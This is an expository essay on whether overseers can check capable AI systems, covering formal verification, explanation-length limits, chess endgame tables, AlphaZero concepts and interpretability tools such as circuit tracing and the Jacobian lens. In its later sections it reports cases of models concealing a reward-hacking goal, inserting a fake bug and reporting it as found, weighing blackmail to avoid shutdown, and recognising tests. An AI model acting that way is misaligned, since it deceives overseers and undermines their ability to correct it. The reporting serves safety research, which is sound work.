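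A proof can also succeed because someone stated the property badly. Suppose the bank's rules use the ratio of debts to income instead of the debts themselves. Raising income while keeping all other features the same would then mean comparing someone who earns £29,000 and owes £12,000 with someone who earns £58,000 and owes £24,000. The bank meant to ask what happens when a person earns more and owes the same amount, so a correct statement has to keep the debts constant and let the ratio fall.

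Some properties are trivially true. If race is not among the features, a solver will immediately prove that changing an applicant's race never changes the decision. Postcode could still act as a proxy for race, and to check for that, an auditor needs data on how the two are related, which the rules don't contain.

The most serious gap is that a solver checks only the properties someone thinks to ask about. A solver could easily have found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death in the pneumonia model, but only if a doctor had asked. MIRI's post quotes a similar 1993 warning from Fox that a formal guarantee is only as good as the designer's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. Fox adds that no designer can completely describe the surroundings in which a real system operates. A proof about the rules also doesn't cover input errors, such as an incorrectly entered income.

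Reading can help even when a machine does the checking. An overseer who reads part of a system may notice a strange rule and turn it into a query for the solver. This works only if the overseer knows what the features mean. If a feature is labelled only "column 17", the overseer would hardly know which direction of change to object to.

### Programs too long to review

Much the same applies to programs written by AI systems. Every line may be readable, with sensible names and comments, but the whole program may still be too long for anyone to review. Suppose an AI system rewrites a program of 500,000 lines in another language, and a careful reviewer can read 200 lines an hour. The review would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, and the AI system might revise the program again before the reviewer finished.

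Developers who rewrite a program already have a property to check, which is that the new program should behave as the old one did. They can run both on the same inputs and investigate any differences. However, these tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, and a rewrite that matches the old program also keeps its mistakes. If a program has no predecessor, people must first write down what it should do.

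Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, can give stronger assurance than testing. MIRI's post lists flight control systems, pacemakers, compilers and the cores of operating systems among its uses, so the method can work for important software, but developers usually apply it selectively. The post cites a 1995 estimate by Bowen and Hinchey that a well-known project on CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software, used formal techniques on only about a tenth of the system. AI systems may reduce the work by writing proofs as well as code. Someone would still have to decide which parts matter most and check that the specification describes what users need.

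### Proofs that a program can check

This approach seems best suited to mathematics, because mathematicians already state their claims precisely. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) discusses a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946, Paul Erdős had conjectured an upper limit on the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using methods from a distant part of number theory. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and presented it in a form others could follow.

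People checked that proof by reading it. Others then tried to check it with Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to verify. This verification doesn't require understanding the subject, and in principle it works for long proofs too. In theory, a person would then need to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

Park describes two attempts that show why even this can be difficult. In one, an automated system needed number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's libraries, so it used placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed a formal proof, but only by assuming the two deepest results the argument depends on.

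The second problem is much less serious than the first. The assumptions appear openly in the theorem, so a mathematician can see what remains unproved, and Park presents the assumed results as long-established human work. The main risk is that someone has stated them incorrectly in Lean. Placeholders are more dangerous because a theorem can look right while its definitions are empty. If a definition of "valid arrangement" accidentally excludes every arrangement, any claim about all valid arrangements is true, including the claim that none of them breaks the ceiling. A reader has to follow the definitions far enough to find the error.

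Park's account is second-hand, and his essay argues for more public funding of mathematics, so he has a reason to stress the need for human experts. The two attempts are still good examples of what experts have to check after a computer has accepted a proof. They also suggest that this work could become easier as people add checked definitions to a shared library, because later proofs can use those definitions without everyone examining them again.

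He proposes that AI systems used for consequential reasoning should have to state their most important claims in a form a machine can check. He accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question. The proposal suits claims about a system's rules, such as the bank's property about income. It is much harder to apply to a claim that a particular applicant will repay a loan, because that depends on facts no proof checker can verify.

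## Why a highly capable system could exceed what its overseers can check

A solver or a proof checker can examine far more than a person can read, but somebody still has to choose the statement to check and understand what it means. This is harder when the system is better at its task than anyone who oversees it. The argument that such a system would exceed its overseers has three premises and a conclusion:

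1. A system that outperforms people uses distinctions that people do not use.
2. Nobody can describe some of these distinctions briefly in human terms.
3. Overseers can check only what someone can describe to them briefly in terms they know.
4. Therefore, part of what drives the system's decisions goes unchecked.

How worrying the conclusion is depends on how long the problem would last. A system is inscrutable today if nobody has yet found an explanation that its overseers could follow. Somebody may still find one, as Shapiro's team did for an endgame that masters had thought no complete set of rules could cover. A system is inscrutable in practice if an explanation exists but overseers lack the time, money or training to use it. It is inscrutable in principle if no explanation would be enough, however long people studied it.

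Overseers could lose track of a system even if they could understand it in principle. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One, a professor, expected that once AI systems can carry out whole cycles of research, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them. This is only one person's forecast, but if it is right, decisions could go unchecked even if each has a good explanation.

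### How short a complete explanation can be

The most obvious complete explanation of a neural network is the network itself, written out as a program and its weights. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate how much of this a person could read. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and a word averages 4.6 characters. Someone who read at that speed around the clock would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which Suzuki and Wang regard as extremely small for 2026, has 56 billion bits if each weight takes 8 bits. Reading it would take 14 years, or about 42 years at eight hours a day.

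The arithmetic rules out reading the weights, but it doesn't rule out a shorter equivalent. A text that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, and one line of code describes it completely. Suzuki and Wang therefore prove a theorem about how short an equivalent could be. It implies that a system can't combine good performance in a complex environment with an explanation that is both short and completely faithful:

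E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here E is an average over questions X and the answers Y that people want. The other symbols mean the following:

- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives the answer Y to the question X. The first term is small when the system performs well.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of how the system behaves on X, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes.
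- C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. A high average means a complex environment.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer.

The theorem covers any system that runs on a computer, including one that answers partly at random. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang assume only that a readable explanation has to be short, without defining readability further, and this is enough for an impossibility result.

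A coding argument shows why the inequality holds:

1. Start with a completely faithful explanation of how the system behaves on a question. A program can calculate the probability of each answer from it.
2. The program can then use a code that gives likely answers short codewords. An answer with probability 1/8 needs about 3 bits, and in general an answer with probability Q needs about −log₂ Q.
3. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reproduce the wanted answer.
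4. Together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces this answer, or they would give a shorter one.

Suppose the shortest program for a long technical document is a million bits long, and the codeword is 200,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs about 800,000 bits. In plain English characters, that is roughly 25,000 words, so reading the explanation for one answer would take about an hour and three quarters.

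The theorem soundly supports the premise about brevity only where the answers themselves are long and complicated. A bank's decision is a single word, and a very short program can print "approve", so the inequality allows a very short explanation, such as "the system approves this application with probability 0.97". If the figure is exact, this explanation is completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, which concerns what a system does. But it gives the applicant no reason for the decision, whereas a faithful explanation in the ordinary sense states what produced it. Suzuki and Wang point out that a system's output can include its internal states, and the theorem then applies to those as well.

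Nobody can measure how complex a real environment is in this sense. Suzuki and Wang argue that writing good text is probably complex, because no program did it well before large language models. They present this as a hypothesis, and a short program that wrote equally well would refute it.

The constant c also obscures how much the interpretation program already contains. If that program contained an entire language model, the explanation of that model could be a single character. The human equivalent is what the reader already knows. "There is a delayed skewer" is a short explanation, but only for a chess player. Teaching people new concepts can therefore make later explanations shorter, so the premise about brevity depends partly on which concepts people can learn.

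### Whether an overseer needs a complete explanation

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers should judge an insight into a model by the decisions it makes possible. Even a partial insight can rule out a hypothesis about why a model fails. A doctor who learns that a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk knows enough to stop using it, whatever else the model does.

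A solver can also prove that a property holds in every case without describing how the system works. The third premise is therefore too strong. People can check some consequences of a distinction that nobody can describe, as long as they can state which consequences they want to rule out.

Incomplete explanations are much less useful when overseers need to know that something is absent. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular input appears. An explanation could be right about 99.9% of a model's decisions and still leave out this rule. Orgad and colleagues question whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no capacity for deception without understanding how it makes decisions, or find backdoors by testing its behaviour alone. They conclude that people can't fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it. The advice to explain only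 the important parts also assumes that overseers know which parts those are.

### Endgame tables and the people who played against them

A useful explanation has to be quick enough to apply as well as short. One complete method for playing chess perfectly is to follow every possible line of play to its end and choose a move that guarantees the best result against any defence. A programmer could write this method on a page, but it is useless because no person or computer could carry it out for the whole game. Suzuki and Wang's measure ignores computing time, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

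Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, made perfect play possible for endgames with only a few pieces. His tables come from working backwards:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, once for each side to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
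5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new position qualifies. The remaining positions are draws.

If the program also records the round in which it marked each position, the table shows how many moves a win takes. The table contains no rules, and no concepts beyond the positions and their results.

In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, bet that he could win with a queen against a rook while Thompson's table played the defence. He could have won the starting position in 31 moves and was allowed 50, but he failed. He studied the endgame for about two weeks, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on his fiftieth move.

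Two bishops against a knight was harder still. Chess books had generally listed it as a draw because of a defensive position that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table of 1983 showed that the bishops usually win, although it can take them 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British authority on endgame studies, studied this endgame and played a match against the complete table, but he came away without a set of rules that covered the whole endgame. Browne's and Roycroft's experience shows that even an expert with access to perfect answers may learn rather little about the reasons for them, although two people's experience can't show what is beyond everyone.

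The tables also show that the first premise is false as a general claim. A table outplays every grandmaster without using any unfamiliar concept, so a machine's superior results may come from speed and search instead of from concepts that people lack. But overseers still face much the same difficulty. If the defender has just two reasonable replies at each turn, a win in 12 moves involves 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines of play, and a win in 30 moves involves about 537 million. A person can understand every step in the construction of the table and still not have time to find out why one move wins and another only draws.

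Overseers of a chess endgame table have a considerable advantage because checkmate has an exact definition. A program can also check each entry in the table against the positions one move away. Customer loyalty and patient health have no equally clear definition. If a program searching for ways to improve them uses a poor substitute measure, faster search will only make it better at finding actions that score well without achieving the goal.

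### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess using both search and learned concepts. Its neural network judges positions and guides the search. The program learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it had as good a chance as any program of developing an understanding of chess entirely unlike a human's.

A 2022 study found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. According to The Decoder, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a human concept from activity inside a network. They tested for concepts such as king safety and material advantage on positions from about 100,000 human games. The network learned the value of the pieces first and then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst, much as people might. So a program can play better than any person while using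 many human concepts. However, a probe can find only the concept it was built to detect, so the study couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge has no human counterpart.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for that remaining knowledge and tried to teach it. They proceeded in three main stages:

1. They searched for concepts in AlphaZero's network, each represented by a particular pattern of activity.
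2. They kept those that seemed new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples.
3. They found positions in which each concept mattered, and turned them into puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, attempted chess puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about the same concepts, and then attempted new ones. All four scored better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues infer that the concepts lie at the frontier of human understanding, and call the study a preliminary proof of concept.

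The grandmasters' improvement is evidence against assuming that people cannot learn a concept just because they do not use it. But there were only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. A more important limitation is that the researchers deliberately kept concepts that another network could learn from examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about the discarded concepts, which may have been the hardest for people to learn.

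Someone who can find AlphaZero's move may still be unable to state the concept behind it. Other studies have found that people can predict a system's decisions and still state the wrong rule. Experience with the board game Go points to a similar gap. In a press article that Graham reposted on a chess forum, a player describes learning from AI more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, adds that top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the machines' moves. An overseer with good intuition might notice a strange decision but have trouble justifying the objection to others.

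### Concepts with no human counterpart

Some of the distinctions a model uses might be impossible to teach to people. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a language model could rely on internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas doesn't qualify, since anyone who knows what people and fish are can understand what a mermaid is.

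Part of their case is mathematical. A property of a model's internal state is the set of possible states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many such sets, too many for even an infinite list to contain. But one can list all finite descriptions in order of length. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

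Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and a list of states can describe any property, but that list can be too long for a person to read. A network of just 40 units that are either on or off has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. Describing an arbitrary property takes one bit per state to record whether that state has the property, and reading those bits around the clock would take about 270 years.

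This argument alone gives overseers no reason to worry. It applies equally to a room with 40 light switches, most of whose possible patterns mean nothing and affect nothing. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties of a network are noise, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people cannot understand. They propose looking for an internal structure that meets three conditions:

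- researchers can find it reliably in different contexts;
- changing it has consistent effects on what the model does;
- attempts to describe its meaning remain weak or unstable.

The proposal usefully separates locating a structure from understanding it. Suppose a structure in a model responds to a deceptive promise, music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that reverses a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. All four are broken expectations, but the model might be using a more precise distinction. Researchers could then know where the structure is and what happens when they suppress it, without knowing what it represents.

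Pierucci and colleagues also suggest why such structures could have gone unnoticed. Most methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search for something that matches it, so the results look familiar. This is a fair criticism of the AlphaZero probes, but it explains only why there is little evidence either way. Because language models learn mainly from human text, there is good reason to expect considerable overlap with human concepts.

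Their third condition also can't establish that a concept is beyond people in principle. Even after ten descriptions fail, an eleventh may succeed. AlphaZero's concepts had no names either, yet grandmasters learned something from them. At most, such an experiment could show that a structure is inscrutable today, though further failures would gradually make the stronger claim more plausible. Current knowledge of language models' internals doesn't settle the question.

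An overseer mainly needs to know whether an unnamed structure affects decisions that people care about. Safety tests check for behaviour that people have already named, such as manipulation or seeking power. Pierucci and colleagues argue that these names may describe what a model does but not why it does it. A test can still catch harmful behaviour without the right explanation, but overseers would have more trouble predicting when that behaviour would appear in untested situations.

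### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Pierucci and colleagues and makes two claims about advanced AI. The first is that some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that for some decisions, no human will be able to fully understand any completely accurate explanation. The claims overlap heavily, but the first is about what a system can provide and the second is about what people can understand.

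He illustrates the first with a neural network that assesses mortgage applications using a hundred features. A report listing every feature and weight would be accurate but unhelpful. One listing only the two most important features would be easy to read but would omit the other 98, which also contributed to the decision.

An incomplete explanation can be accurate, although the example treats it as inaccurate. If those two features are a sufficient reason, the statement "these two features determine the decision, whatever the values of the other 98" is accurate, even though it doesn't describe everything the network calculated. Yampolskiy's point holds when the smallest sufficient reason is long. If it contains 60 features, any shorter explanation leaves out a feature that could have changed the decision.

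His more general argument compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. An explanation is useful only if it is shorter than the full model, but no method can shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so a lossless method cannot give every N-bit string its own shorter code. No method can shorten as many as one in 500 of the N-bit strings by ten bits or more.

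The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are random. A system that makes good decisions has found regularities in its subject, and regularities allow compression. Whether there are enough regularities for a readable explanation depends on the subject. Short rules did well on criminal records, but nobody has found comparable rules for ordinary language. The compression argument therefore shows that unexplainable decisions are possible, but further evidence is needed to identify which systems make them.

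Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain. He would discourage this because the system would sometimes reject the best decision, and doing so could be unsafe. In medicine, patients would get a worse treatment if the best one had no short justification. But an organisation might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions to be able to find the system's mistakes. It can make that choice only if it can estimate how much worse the decisions would be.

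His claim about comprehension draws on limits of memory, attention and intelligence. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because IQ compares people with one another, and no scale gives the IQ needed to understand a concept. People also understand difficult subjects by writing things down, dividing the work and building on what earlier generations learned. His stronger point is that some explanations are proofs. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, but the proofs for other decisions could be too long for anyone to go through. The proofs for Thompson's longest wins are already close to that length, unless somebody finds a shorter way to justify them.

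Yampolskiy adds that people can't fully explain themselves either. They recognise faces without knowing how, and experiments on split-brain patients show that people invent reasons after the fact. Organisations nevertheless supervise employees by watching their results and limiting what each can do alone. These methods can also work for AI systems, but less well if the results are hard to judge or the system behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

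### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. Someone who can't factorise a large number can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. Machine-checked proofs extend this to long mathematical arguments. In such cases, an overseer can check the system's answer without knowing which unfamiliar concepts led to it.

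Overseers don't need to be as capable as the system they oversee when they have a quick and reliable way to check its work, but many important decisions have no such check. A lender finds out whether a borrower will repay only after several years, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Advice on economic policy may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

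An example of a mistake is much easier to confirm than the absence of mistakes. If overseers asked an AI system whether a program it wrote could leak a password, an example of a leak would be more useful than a report that it had found none.

A system may give a thousand answers that all pass their checks, using a method that fails on the next problem. This matters a great deal if the overseer uses past answers to decide whether the system can work without supervision. It isn't a problem for factorisation, because the overseer can check each new pair of factors in the same way.

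### Whether a capable system could teach its overseers

A system that exceeds its overseers might be able to help them catch up. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes explanation through dialogue, in which a language model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, choose explanations to match, and offer help unprompted over many turns. The paper contrasts this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its participation.

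In one thought experiment, a chess tutor tries to teach a player a new concept, labelled "super_chess_37". The tutor finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and it chooses puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The test of understanding is whether the player can then predict how the concept applies to new positions. In related work, researchers give a model a new word for one of its own concepts so that people and the model can discuss it.

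If this works, it weakens the premise that nobody can put a system's distinctions into human terms, because people can learn new terms. But Kim and colleagues present these as hypothetical examples, and the AlphaZero study is only indirect support. AlphaZero can't hold a conversation. The researchers chose the concepts and puzzles, and the grandmasters studied moves they could examine on a board. A pupil has to take much more on trust when the explanation is spoken or written.

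Time also limits what overseers can check. Suppose an auditor can learn one new concept a day, and a system uses 10,000 that nobody has named. Learning them all would take over 27 years, and the system would be out of date long before then. The auditor would have to choose a few concepts to learn, and might rely on the system's advice about which ones matter.

A model acting as a teacher can also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain their own behavior, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar of their language. They suggest that a person and a model could work out the reasons together, with the person proposing test cases. This is sensible if somebody runs those cases on the model. If the model only predicts what it would do, the two could arrive at a convincing but false explanation.

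Deliberate deception is worse, because the skills of a good teacher would also help a system mislead people. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could give highly believable false explanations and adapt them to a particular listener's limits. A tutor that tracks what its pupil misunderstands would have the information needed to do this. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They saw mid-2025, when they wrote, as an opportunity to learn from models while these were still largely cooperative.

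As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues propose questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings. If the model claims that one component has no role in a decision, researchers can switch that component off and see whether the decision changes. Kim and colleagues expect a deceptive model to struggle to keep its story consistent with such evidence. That is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it, and the method works only if researchers know which component to alter.

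The pupil's test also has to be independent of the teacher. If the model explains a concept, sets the questions and marks the answers, a high score may show only that the pupil has learned the model's account. For a chess concept, researchers can have another program play out the positions to check whether the recommended moves are good. For a concept that a model uses to judge job applicants, they can change the applications and compare the model's decisions with the pupil's predictions.

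## How much of a large language model can be read today

Researchers can check what a large language model claims about itself against the activity inside the model while it produces an answer, or against its chain of thought, the text in which it writes out steps before it answers. The internal activity produces the answer, but it consists of numbers that researchers have to translate into words. Although the chain of thought is already in words, it can leave out whatever drove the answer.

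### Finding features inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and a series of layers updates this list. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a set of artificial neurons, which then processes each token's information.

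Reading neurons one by one doesn't work well, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, try to get round this by training a replacement network to reproduce the neurons' output with more readable units.

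They call these units features, but they are not the features that a rule system takes as input. An internal feature is a pattern that the model computes for itself, such as one that becomes active in text about Texas. Training pushes the replacement network to copy the neurons' output while using few internal features at a time, by minimising

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W‖ a)

Here y is the output of the neurons in one layer and ŷ is the replacement network's copy of it. The activity of an internal feature is a, the size of its effect on later layers is ‖W‖, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The first sum penalises copying errors. The second penalises active features, but tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one. Minimising the total therefore favours using a few features strongly and leaving the rest at zero.

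The largest replacement network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. Typically only about a hundred are active at any token. To label a feature, researchers look at passages that activate it and work out what the passages have in common.

The replacement network is a surrogate model, so it can behave differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues used one in place of the neurons of an 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so agreement on easier text is presumably higher.

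### Tracing one answer

To explain an answer, researchers need to know how the internal features combine. Ameisen and colleagues trace this for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record which internal features are active.
2. Add a correction wherever the replacement network's output differs from the neurons' output, and keep the original attention fixed. The corrected network now gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
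3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 adds 1.5.
4. Discard features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behavior explained.
5. Group the remaining features by meaning and label each group by hand.
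6. Change the activity of a group in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the trace predicts.

The last step is necessary because the corrected network could reach the same answer by a different route.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised connection between the two cities, or by first identifying the state. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activating others that favour naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". Texas is an intermediate concept because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas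 to Austin, so the model used both routes.

The researchers then changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | The model no longer gives a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

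The researchers had found the California features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The Sacramento result is the most convincing of the three because the trace predicted a specific new answer, which a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to produce.

The researchers treat the effect of a change on the model's final output as the best evidence for a trace. Other agreement between traces and tests is less informative, because the way they apply the change guarantees that some features in the earlier layers respond as predicted.

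### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their traces give satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The method takes the original attention as given, so a trace shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. A trace also contains only active features, which is a limitation when an overseer needs to know why something failed to happen.

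Both gaps affected a test in which the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked for instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of the next sentence. The trace showed that the model had assembled the letters separately and had no internal representation of a bomb until it wrote the word. But the trace could not show why the refusal features stayed inactive once the word was written. The new sentence also had its effect largely through attention, and the researchers learned this only by experimenting on the model.

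Tracing is also slow. After the pruning in step 4, a trace often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Someone who did this for 2,000 hours a year could trace 1,000 to 2,000 prompts and, at the same success rate, would get satisfying insight into 250 to 500 of them.

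A model with a hidden goal provides the best evidence that traces could help an auditor. Other researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. They had also penalised it for mentioning those biases, so it did not reveal its goal when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. The model tended to add an unrequested verse about the task after writing a poem, and suppressing the related features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

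The experiment shows that internal activity can reveal a goal that a model conceals in its answers. The test was rather easy, though, because the researchers knew the goal before they looked. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, since the method could well have missed one.

Tracing requires access to a model's weights, so most researchers can't repeat this work on Claude. Anthropic therefore released a version of its tracing tools for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

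### Models trained to be readable

Rudin's advice to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones has a counterpart for language models. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed every part of the model that a given task didn't need.

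One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the model that remained was small enough to follow completely. Neurons in an early layer detect a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double. Attention in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

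This explanation is much more complete than a trace of Claude, but the skill it explains is far simpler. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made the models easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the model that Suzuki and Wang call extremely small for 2026 has 7 billion weights. Gao and colleagues also report early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. That approach would again raise the question of whether a surrogate works the same way as the original.

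### Words that a model has not yet written

A cheaper method asks what the activity inside an ordinary model would tend to make it say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. It works in three steps:

1. Measure how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones.
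2. Average these effects over 1,000 prompts. The average, J, reflects what an activity pattern generally leads the model to say, and leaves out most of what is peculiar to one context.
3. To read the model at a given moment, multiply its current activity by J, then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h_layer, where h_layer and h_final are the lists of numbers at the layer being read and the final layer. Once J is calculated, reading another prompt takes very little computing and produces a ranked list of words.

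For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the exchange on 50 factual questions with one unstated step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so in 70%. These rates don't measure how often the lens would explain an arbitrary prompt, because the researchers chose questions with a known step to look for.

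The patterns that the lens can read make up what the researchers call the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but it had a disproportionate effect on some tasks. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then reported that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

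The model evidently also held the same information outside the J-space and used it there for routine writing. Anthropic says in its summary that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. An overseer who reads the J-space therefore sees much of the model's flexible reasoning but little of its routine processing.

Auditors would mainly want to know about reasoning that a model keeps out of its answers. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" before its text mentioned deception.

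They also tested Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens listed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" before the model had written anything. It also listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for about thirty words like these two, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

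In most of the unaltered runs, a person could tell from the model's written reasoning that it had recognized the test. The internal experiment added evidence that this recognition affected its behavior. A developer who saw no blackmail in the unaltered runs would have overestimated how well the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a document, appears as two words. If models use concepts with no human counterpart, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest they might, the lens can't name them. Its lists don't show how the concepts relate to one another, and some make no sense to the researchers. Harmful behavior that training has made routine might also bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens as one tool among several and don't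 claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique.

### The dispute over relying on internal evidence

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI systems may become extremely powerful before anyone understands how they work, and that developers need the equivalent of a brain scan to find problems such as deception. It sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

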